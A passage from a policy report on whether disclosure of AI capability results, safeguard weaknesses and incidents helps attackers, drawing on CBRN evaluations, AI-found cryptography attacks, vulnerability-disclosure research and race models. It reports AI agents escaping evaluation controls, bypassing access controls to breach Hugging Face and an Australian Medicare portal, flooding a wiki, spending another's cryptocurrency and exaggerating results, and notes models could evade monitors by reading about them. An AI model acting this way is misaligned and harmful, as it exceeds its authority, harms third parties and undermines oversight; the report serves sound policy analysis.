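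When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025, they found very different amounts of detail about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:

- OpenAI gave scores for its o1 model with and without safeguards, and described its methods.
- Anthropic stated whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models had crossed set thresholds, using a "low-refusal" version, but gave no results for the models with their safeguards on.
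- Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors without giving the rates.
- Meta published one sentence about Llama 3.1, stating that it had not detected a meaningful uplift for malicious users.
- DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model.

These models are now old, and the survey predates the American state laws. California now requires summaries, so large developers covered by its law can't stay silent as DeepSeek did.

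Overseers can check very little if a developer publishes only a threshold. *Transformer* quotes an independent analyst who examined OpenAI's biology tests for o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk. The tests were multiple-choice questions, which the analyst considered a poor substitute for measuring how much the model would help someone in practice. The analyst could object only because OpenAI had said what kind of test it used. A developer can publish a test's format, the number of questions and the people it compared the model with, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about making a weapon.

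Comparisons between models are more useful to an attacker than a single threshold. Bowen and colleagues put 39 dangerous chemistry questions to four models. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%. GPT-4o and o1 showed the most knowledge, with 70–75% accuracy, against 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. Someone who wanted help with a chemical weapon could see from these results which model to try, but could have learned much the same by asking all four. Policymakers who read the same results learned that GPT-4o might need stronger safeguards.

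### Access to the model

An attacker who learns that a model could help still has to get it to do so. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bowen and colleagues examined versions of Meta's Llama 3 models retrained to answer every request. The models refused far less often but kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. A score obtained without safeguards is therefore close to what an attacker would get from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the model back. Publishing the score may point attackers to the model, but withholding it leaves the model just as available, so the decision to release the weights matters far more than the decision to publish the score.

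When a developer keeps a model's weights private and offers the model over the internet, attackers have to get past its safeguards, either with prompts or by retraining the model through the developer's own service. Bowen and colleagues noted that Google let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on any data, and they thought this made its safeguards trivial to remove. Few groups other than states could steal an unreleased model or recruit an insider with access to it.

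Published capability results tend to tell outsiders the most about models they cannot use, because they can test the available ones themselves. This is the best reply to the case against publishing, since an attacker needs both new information and a way to act on it.

Publishing a capability result can sometimes help attackers. A novice who could use an open-weight model but would never carefully compare several could learn from a published comparison which one to choose. A result about an unreleased model can become useful later if the developer sells the model or a competitor gives away an equally capable one, because anyone who remembers the result will know what to try. Some results also contain the dangerous information itself. For example, anyone who can follow a published mathematical attack on an encryption scheme can use it, even without access to the model that found it.

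### When defenders gain more

Security researchers commonly publish software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this is often sensible. Programmers can usually fix the code within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. The owner of a website can fix the site at once. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch, publishing the flaw gives attackers little help and prompts users to install the patch.

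Biological vulnerabilities often have no easy repair. There is still no HIV vaccine, and a paper explaining how to make a virus equally hard to vaccinate against would help an attacker far more than a defender. Even a successful vaccine protects only the people who receive it. Some mechanical flaws are similar. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand, building by building.

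Knowledge of an attack may also be useless for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, because much of it exploits how people ordinarily deal with one another. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people cannot simply stop trusting voices they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately left out benefits other than security, such as helping outsiders hold AI laboratories to account, which is the main purpose of the disclosure laws.

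Their conclusion is also less convincing for a summary of a capability test than for a paper containing a method, because health agencies and DNA suppliers can prepare without knowing the testers' protocol. *Transformer* argues that such findings must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately, but a private channel might serve them just as well as publication.

*Transformer* argues that telling the public lets outside experts spot mistakes in a company's tests. Its example is an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users, which OpenAI's testing failed to catch. Outsiders might have caught it, but sycophancy is much less dangerous than help with weapons.

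### Three cryptography cases

In the second half of 2026, AI companies' discoveries in cryptography became public in three ways, none of them a filing under a disclosure law. These cases show how much the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends on what defenders can do with the information.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public from | 28 July | 30 November | 2 December |
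| What it affects | A candidate scheme that nobody had deployed | A family of schemes that includes current US standards | Unnamed algorithms in current use |
| What became public | The method, with working code for a small version | The mathematical results, with an outside assessment | The fact that discoveries exist |
| Who knew earlier | HAWK's designers, from June; US government and industry | Outside cryptographers, from 16 November; the US government | The AI companies and governments |

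The HAWK paper gave attackers almost nothing they could break in practice. *The Hacker News* reports that Anthropic's code recovers a working signing key in under four hours on a 96-core server, but only for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for researchers. For that version, the attack cut the expected work by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Breaking the smaller of the two versions intended for real use would still take an estimated 2^108 operations, which is impractical.

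HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, because the changes needed to make it secure again would have made it uncompetitive. Nobody had to replace an installed system. The designers had known of the attack since June, so private notice alone might have persuaded them to withdraw the scheme. Publication let other cryptographers examine the proof and run the code.

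Attackers may have learned more from the reported cost of finding the attack. Anthropic said it took about $100,000 and 60 hours of work by the model, guided by a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. A government with a comparable model could conclude that similar searches were worth paying for. Most readers had no such model. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a blog post written the next day, noted that Claude Mythos, the model used to find the attack, was still unreleased.

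*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the November papers also came from unreleased Claude models. The papers concern lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because they expect it to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic found a quantum attack on some lattices with extra internal structure, the type that the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on.

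Nobody can use this attack at present, though it sounds far more dangerous than the HAWK attack. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. The discovery matters because it shows that enlarging these schemes in a certain way adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. Attackers gained a line of research that may become more valuable, since CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. CIRG does not know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

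Besides the mathematics, defenders gained advice from CIRG, which recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another. It also told organisations not to delay moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Without that advice, news of an attack on quantum-resistant cryptography might have persuaded some organisations to wait.

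Anthropic also reported that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice schemes with ordinary computers, or unstructured-lattice schemes with quantum computers. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure, and asked AI companies to keep reporting which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. Such reports may save attackers some wasted effort, but they help defenders more, because defenders can choose which scheme to use. Health agencies have no comparable choice about which pathogens people are vulnerable to.

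On 2 December, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

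Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. A state with strong AI models and good mathematicians learned something more useful, namely that a search for weaknesses in existing cryptography had succeeded. It may also have received clues from guidance the NSA issued the same day. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the guidance told operators of classified and military systems to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites and sign software. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken these methods, and the government had never approved them for such systems. The list may therefore reveal nothing, and neither attackers nor ordinary defenders can tell whether it does.

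The announcement gave defenders a reason to hurry. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies supported a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography. But a bank or hospital can't work out from the announcement which of its systems to replace first. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the public and the security community have only "breadcrumbs" to work from. As he understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

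Withholding the details may still have been right. Replacing cryptography takes years. An executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems converted by the end of 2030. A flaw in a widely used algorithm is therefore closer to the master-key problem than to an ordinary software bug. Whitehouse said that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic and that automatic updates will bring it to more people, but no update can protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied and stored. Outsiders can't judge whether publication would do more harm than good, because the agencies have kept secret which algorithms are weak and how difficult the attack is.

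### Evidence from actual attackers

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using an AI developer's published capability result to choose a model or plan an attack. The nearest parallel is Al-Zawahiri's memo, which concerned public warnings about weapons, not test results. The cryptography cases do not provide one either, because nobody had deployed HAWK, nobody can yet carry out the lattice attack, and the December details remain secret.

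This lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that publishing capability results doesn't help attackers. Attackers seldom explain where they got an idea, and the al-Qaeda memo was found only by chance. If the police find that a suspect asked a chatbot for help, they may be unable to tell whether a safety report, a news story or simple curiosity prompted the request.

Suppose investigators could trace a published result's influence in one of every 20 attacks it influenced. If such results had influenced ten attacks, there would be about a 60% chance that investigators had traced none of them. If they had influenced 100 attacks, the chance would be less than 1%. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against a large and frequent effect, such as a wave of cyberattacks prompted by system cards. It is almost no help in judging whether a result has encouraged one or two people to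 attempt a biological weapon.

Defenders' successes are also easier to see. HAWK's designers announced their withdrawal publicly, while an attacker who had learned something useful would have kept quiet. A count of known cases will therefore tend to make publication look beneficial, even for kinds of information that help attackers more.

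## Whether publishing safeguard weaknesses and incident details helps attackers

Unlike most capability results, a published safeguard weakness or detailed incident account can give an attacker a working method. Software engineers have debated for decades when to publish such information, and researchers have measured some of the effects of publishing it.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

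Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can keep quiet, or tell only the company that makes the program and let it decide what to do. They can also publish the flaw at once, even if no patch exists, which is called full disclosure. Coordinated disclosure means telling the company first, and the public once a fix is out or a deadline has passed.

Secrecy protects users only until attackers find the flaw on their own, and it gives the company little reason to fix it quickly. According to *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), most people in the debate over full disclosure agreed that publishing flaws leads to more attacks. Supporters expected the threat of those attacks to make companies write patches faster, while opponents doubted that faster patches were worth the damage.

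Publishing a flaw only after a deadline keeps some of the pressure on the company to patch it, without setting off an immediate wave of attacks. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw confidential and a company that then decides when to release a patch. In the model, the company typically patches later than would be best for society. The public body can therefore reduce the total harm by shortening the confidential period, and a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. The right deadline for a real flaw depends on how soon attackers would find it and how much damage they would do, both of which are hard to predict.

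### Attacks and patches after publication

Bilge and Dumitras, working at the antivirus company Symantec, measured the increase in attacks. Symantec had records of the files downloaded and the malicious software detected on 11 million ordinary computers. They searched the older records for files known to exploit published flaws to see when each file had first appeared.

They found 18 flaws, published between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had been using before publication. Security specialists call these zero-days because defenders have had no time to prepare. No one had previously reported such attacks on 11 of the 18. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before publication, and for 15 of the flaws they had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

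After publication, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. The upper end probably exaggerates the change, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before publication and detections afterwards, and antivirus software detects an attack more easily once its makers know what to look for. The sample also includes only flaws for which somebody already had a working attack, so the figures are weaker evidence about flaws that no attacker had yet found. Still, it is plausible that a few skilled groups used the flaws sparingly against chosen targets, and that many others joined in once the flaws were public. Of the flaws that attackers began using only after publication, 42% were in use within 30 days.

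Publication also speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT, which coordinates responses to software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public database. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For a company with a 10% chance of releasing its patch in any week, an increase to 25% would cut the average wait from ten weeks to four. The flaws were not published at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that people choose to publish.

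Faster patches help only the users who install them. Bilge and Dumitras cited an estimate that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 update mechanisms. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack users who have not installed it. A company that sells software for others to run therefore finds it hard to fix a serious flaw without disclosing something about it.

Attackers now move much faster than they did when Bilge and Dumitras collected their data. Google's analysts estimated that, among flaws that attackers used, the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018. By 2024, it came one day before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates an average of seven days before the patch for 2025 (Kutscher,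 2026). The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published, high-severity flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

Publication may still matter despite the negative average, because the average describes only the first attackers to use each flaw, and many others could follow. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before patches arrived in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. The later groups may have learned of the flaws from the patches or the publicity.

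None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This may be changing, because in the 2026 incidents OpenAI's agents found and exploited flaws in other organisations' systems without being asked. An AI that can turn a brief description of a flaw into working attack code makes publication more dangerous, especially because it helps people who could not have written the code themselves. The same AI can also help attackers find unpublished flaws, which makes secrecy less effective.

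### A worked example of three policies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a certain flaw without help. The company takes three months to fix it if nobody applies pressure, one month under a private deadline, and one week if the flaw is already public.

| Policy | Fix arrives after | Chance that attackers know before the fix | Expected days of attack |
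|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Three months | 27% | 13 |
| Private report with a deadline | One month | 10% | 1.5 |
| Immediate publication | One week | Nearly 100% | 7 |

The chance that attackers miss the flaw three months in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance that they find it is about 27%. The last column assumes that attackers who find the flaw do so, on average, halfway through a month and then use it every day until it is fixed.

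Immediate publication seems better than secrecy by that measure, but the column doesn't account for the number of attackers. Publication does more harm than secrecy if it attracts more than about twice as many attackers, and a twofold increase was the smallest that Bilge and Dumitras found. The private report does best in either case, because it gets the flaw fixed fairly quickly without telling anyone else how to use it.

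That advantage disappears if the company often misses its deadline. Suppose the company has a one-in-five chance of missing it, and the finder publishes the flaw anyway if that happens. Attackers then have a 28% chance of learning of the flaw before it is fixed, about the same as under secrecy. A finder who extends the deadline avoids that outcome but weakens the pressure on the next company to meet its deadline.

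The result also depends on the assumed 10%. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that for a long time there was hardly any public evidence on how often two people find the same flaw. It describes research by the RAND Corporation, which had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. At that rate, the risk is 1.5% for three months of secrecy and 0.5% for one month, so a slow fix adds little risk. The true risk is higher, because RAND could not count flaws that other people found and kept to themselves.

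AI may instead raise the rate at which attackers find flaws. If attackers had a 40% chance of finding the flaw each month, they would have a 78% chance of finding it within three months. The company would have to fix it in about six days to bring the risk back down to 10%. Long periods of confidentiality would then protect very few people.

### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

A software patch usually removes the mistake that caused the flaw. Some safeguard weaknesses can be fixed the same way, such as an error in the code that decides which conversations a monitor will check. But a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training, and there may be no single mistake to correct. The developer can train the model on examples of the weakness or add another filter, but a closely related weakness may remain.

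The advice to publish a weakness once it is fixed changes if the fix is incomplete. Suppose a fix stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but publication leads to 20 times as many attempts. Twice as many attempts would then succeed as before the fix. The developer can avoid most of this increase by announcing that it found and reduced a certain type of weakness, without publishing a working example. Outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of how well the fix works, unless someone independent has tested it.

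The same problem arises when a model misbehaves without an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that no known remedy reliably stops models from acting against their developers' wishes. A deadline can make a company work harder, but the company can't apply a solution that researchers haven't found.

Developers that run models on their own servers have an advantage over companies whose customers install their software. They can change a safeguard for every customer at once, so nobody remains exposed because they forgot to install an update. They also don't have to distribute a patch that attackers can study. This makes it more practical to fix a flaw quietly, and removes one of the usual reasons for telling customers about it.

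The advantage is smaller when one weakness affects several companies' models, which can happen because developers use similar training methods and data. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and that company's announcement of its fix may prompt attackers to try the same attack on the others' models. If the researcher tells all of them, a single deadline for publication would probably expose at least one. For example, if five developers each have an 80% chance of finishing a fix within a month, the chance that all five will is only 33%.

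Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so for those copies the period before the fix in the worked example would never end. Publishing a weakness in such a model gives little extra help to attackers who can retrain it to remove its safeguards, but more to people who can only type a prompt.

Unlike ordinary software, an AI model could also read about its own safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that details of safeguards inside an AI company could help a misaligned model, as well as a human adversary, evade them. This would require a model that tries to evade its monitors and can find the document, and the paper gives no case in which publication had this effect. The risk is still a reason to keep a monitor's exact blind spots out of public reports,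 since the developer may rely on that monitor to catch misbehaviour by its own models.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI companies have adopted coordinated disclosure more readily for conventional software flaws than for weaknesses in their models. OpenAI's policy on assigning public identification numbers to flaws covers technical vulnerabilities in its products, but excludes unsafe behaviour by its models and ways around their rules, for which it directs people to other channels. The separation makes some sense, because a team that repairs servers may not know how to retrain a model. But it leaves safeguard weaknesses outside a system that lets different organisations refer to the same flaw and track it.

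*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed bringing more of the software approach to AI. It recommended a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes and legally protect researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would send reports to everyone a flaw might affect, including other developers.

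A shared system would directly address weaknesses that work on several models, but more people would know about each weakness before it was fixed. If five organisations received a report and each had a 2% chance of leaking it within a month, the combined chance of a leak would be almost 10%, about the same as the chance of attackers finding the flaw unaided in the worked example. The coordinator could reduce this risk by first sending a general description, then sending a working example only to developers whose models appear to be affected.

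The proposal mainly concerns flaws that outsiders find, but much of what disclosure laws cover comes from developers' own tests. In coordinated disclosure, an outside finder can pressure a company that would prefer to wait by setting a deadline for publishing the flaw. When only the developer knows about a weakness in its safeguards, nobody else can set that deadline, so the developer alone decides how quickly to fix it and whether to tell anyone.

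Outside testers can supply some of that pressure without publishing a method. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. The paper also describes a three-week test in which David Rein, of the evaluator METR, found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. The companies could act on the testers' private reports, and the public could later learn that the tests had taken place and been useful.

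These are successes that the participants chose to describe. They show that private testing can improve safeguards, but not how often developers leave reported weaknesses unfixed. A public record of when a developer received each report and when it finished the fix would help show how often this happens, and would be of almost no use to attackers if it left out the method of attack.

### What an incident report needs to contain

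An incident report is useful if it explains what caused the incident, how much harm it did and how the developer responded. Someone trying to copy the incident wants a different level of detail about the same things.

| Subject | Useful to defenders and overseers | Useful to an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Which control failed, and why nobody noticed sooner | The exact prompts, code or sequence of steps |
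| Scale | How many victims there were, what they lost and for how long | Which victims still have the same flaw |
| Response | What the developer changed, whom it told and when | What the developer still cannot detect |

The two columns overlap most when defenders need the method to protect themselves. The owner of a hacked server has to know where the flaw is, and other people who use the same software may too. A private warning works for a few people, but one sent to thousands will probably leak, so a public warning that names the affected software and gives a temporary remedy may be safer.

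OpenAI's report on a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website shows how much a company can publish without giving attackers instructions. As Forlini describes it, the site first blocked the model, which then got around the access controls while questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. A second model grading the first one's work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. OpenAI said it had since improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

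Other developers can learn from the part about the grader. If an automated grader rewards a model for an answer obtained by breaking in, training may make the model break in more often. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's models may have learned such behaviour this way. A criminal gains much less from the same account, because the report did not name the website and the public could not use the internal model.

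### Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with human operators making a few important decisions. The company closed the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

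Security researchers complained that the report included no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as network addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces to see whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Some researchers also doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and the report contained too little evidence for them to check the claim.

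The omission is difficult to justify as protection against imitators. A network address that one group of spies has used is almost worthless to another group. Publishing it does let the original group see which of its traces defenders can recognise and replace them. But the group must already have known that somebody had noticed it, because Anthropic had closed its accounts. Anthropic may have given the indicators to the authorities or the victims, but that would not have helped an organisation that did not know it was a target.

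An imitator could learn more from what Anthropic did publish. The report set out the stages of the campaign and how the operators divided the work between themselves and the AI, which makes it a template hazard in Bostrom's terms. Defenders and legislators needed much of this to understand why the case was new. The report also disclosed that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results or invented login details that didn't work. An imitator would learn from this to check Claude's claims, but anyone using Claude for such work would soon discover the problem anyway.

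Indicators would probably not have stayed useful for long. Kutscher advises organisations to look for unusual behaviour as well as fixed indicators, because attackers change their equipment so quickly. A fuller description of how the intrusions appeared in the victims' records could have helped defenders recognise a later AI-run attack by someone else. It would also have given attackers some idea of what to hide, so it might have been best to share the finest details with security teams and not the general public.

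### OpenAI's late disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing evaluation escaped their intended controls and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models exploited vulnerabilities and reached a limited amount of private data, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). After this breach, OpenAI began publishing reports on other cases of misbehaviour.

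Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had revealed it. The agents had written about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had handled the episode as a case of misalignment, like others it had already shared, while the Hugging Face breach went through a conventional security procedure. The category matters because a security procedure normally includes telling the owner of the affected system, whereas researchers who classify the same event as an interesting training failure may not think to tell anyone outside.

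On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six new reports. Fried and Sabin report that the company promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, would take longer. OpenAI said it might give an initial notice before finishing an investigation, but could delay the details for reasons of security, legal duty or responsible disclosure.

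By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and the company had found or disclosed them only months later, Forlini reports. It learned of three of the four latest incidents in August or September. In one of these, a model spent cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. A publication rule could not have brought such a report forward by much, because the company first had to notice the event.

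### The Medicare portal breach

The delay hurt OpenAI most in Australia, where one of its agents broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

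OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

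The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

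The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, then at least 29 more to tell the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and a notification requirement could have shortened the second. California's 15-day limit would have cut the 29 days roughly in half if it had applied, but a breach in which nobody was hurt may well fall outside the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

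The risk of helping attackers was a good reason not to publish the details in August, because the portal still had the flaw and the agent had shown that someone could run instructions on the server without an account or password. That risk did not justify keeping the details from the agency, the only organisation able to repair the portal. In *Report a cyber security system risk*, Services Australia asks anyone who finds a possible weakness in its systems to report it as soon as possible.

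OpenAI gave a different reason for waiting. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation and then send a detailed account, and that it later accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

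A complete account does have advantages. In its email, OpenAI could tell the agency that its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. An earlier notice might have had to leave that open, and might have caused unnecessary alarm. But the agency had its own logs to examine, and Kutscher warns that the common practice of keeping logs for only 90 days can prevent organisations from discovering how an intruder got in. An organisation with that policy would have had one week left to examine its logs when OpenAI's email arrived.

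The documents also show why the company and the agency should agree on a publication date. Information Age reports that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An early announcement could have sent attackers to a portal that the agency was still repairing. A private notice in August, even an incomplete one, would have given the agency almost another month to find and fix the flaw before anyone had to decide what to tell the public.

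## What race models say about rivals seeing each other's capabilities

Publishing capabilities could do harm even if it helps no attackers, because rival developers or states might read the disclosures and race harder. Researchers have studied this danger with formal models in which each competitor chooses its best option given what it expects the others to do. These models can show which assumptions are needed to conclude that openness makes a race more or less dangerous, but they can't establish how a real company will react to a safety report.

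The main models lead to different conclusions. In one from 2013, information about rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger. In a 2023 generalisation of that model, the effect depends on how much luck there is in the race. In a model from September 2026, competitors can hold each other back, but often only if they see each other's progress soon enough.

### A race that the slightest lead decides

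Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model, which a journal published in 2016, needs three quantities:

- x is a team's capability. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- s is the team's safety level, which it chooses between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
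- η is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Safety work slows a team down, so its score in the race is x − s. The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − η if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

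A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one. If μ is 3, a strong team may be so far ahead that a weak one couldn't catch up even by dropping all its precautions.

In each of three situations, Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The table gives the results for two teams, with risks calculated from the paper's formulas for η = 1 and μ = 2. "Min" means the smaller of two values, and is needed because safety can't exceed 1.

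| What teams know | Safety level of the winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | min(1, μ/2η) | 0% |
| Only their own capability | min(1, x/(1 + η)) | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | min(1, gap/η) | 42% |

A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it lowers s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and each extra win is worth ηs more to it than a win by its rival. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is 0.01 higher. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2η).

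With private information, a team knows its own capability x, and its chance of winning is x/μ instead of a half, where μ is the maximum capability. A strong team will probably win without cutting corners, so it has more to lose from a disaster and chooses more safety. Danger arises when both teams are weak, because the winner is then a team that chose less safety.

With public information, the capability gap between the two teams determines the winner's safety. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.9. The leader sets its safety at 0.3/0.9, or one third, which leaves a two-thirds chance of disaster. To win, the other team would have to lower its own safety to just under 0.033, leaving it about a 3.3% chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − 0.9) × 1/3, which is also about 0.033, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader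 chose any more safety, its rival would have a reason to undercut it.

Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, but they also found that public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. For example, with η = 0.5 and μ = 1, their formulas give a 42% risk with public information and 56% with private.

With η = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 12% to 27%, because the two strongest teams are more likely to be close in capability. Under private information, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only a weak winner is dangerous and it becomes less likely that all the teams are weak.

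Complete ignorance is always the safest situation in the model, but a disclosure law can't create it. In 2013, the three researchers thought real AI projects were close to that state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A frontier developer that has tested its models now knows a good deal about its own capability. A disclosure law can change whether the developer's rivals know it too.

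### The objection to a certain winner

The 2013 result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a blog post based partly on joint work with Nuño Sempere, compares such a rule to a cliff, because a team just behind its rival can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety. Any prize, however small, is worth some even smaller extra risk, so each team keeps giving up more safety to get ahead of the other.

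The post replaces the cliff with a slope, on which extra effort only improves a team's chances. A team should then move resources from safety to capability only if:

**relative fall in its chance of safe AI ÷ relative rise in its chance of winning < relative loss if the rival wins**

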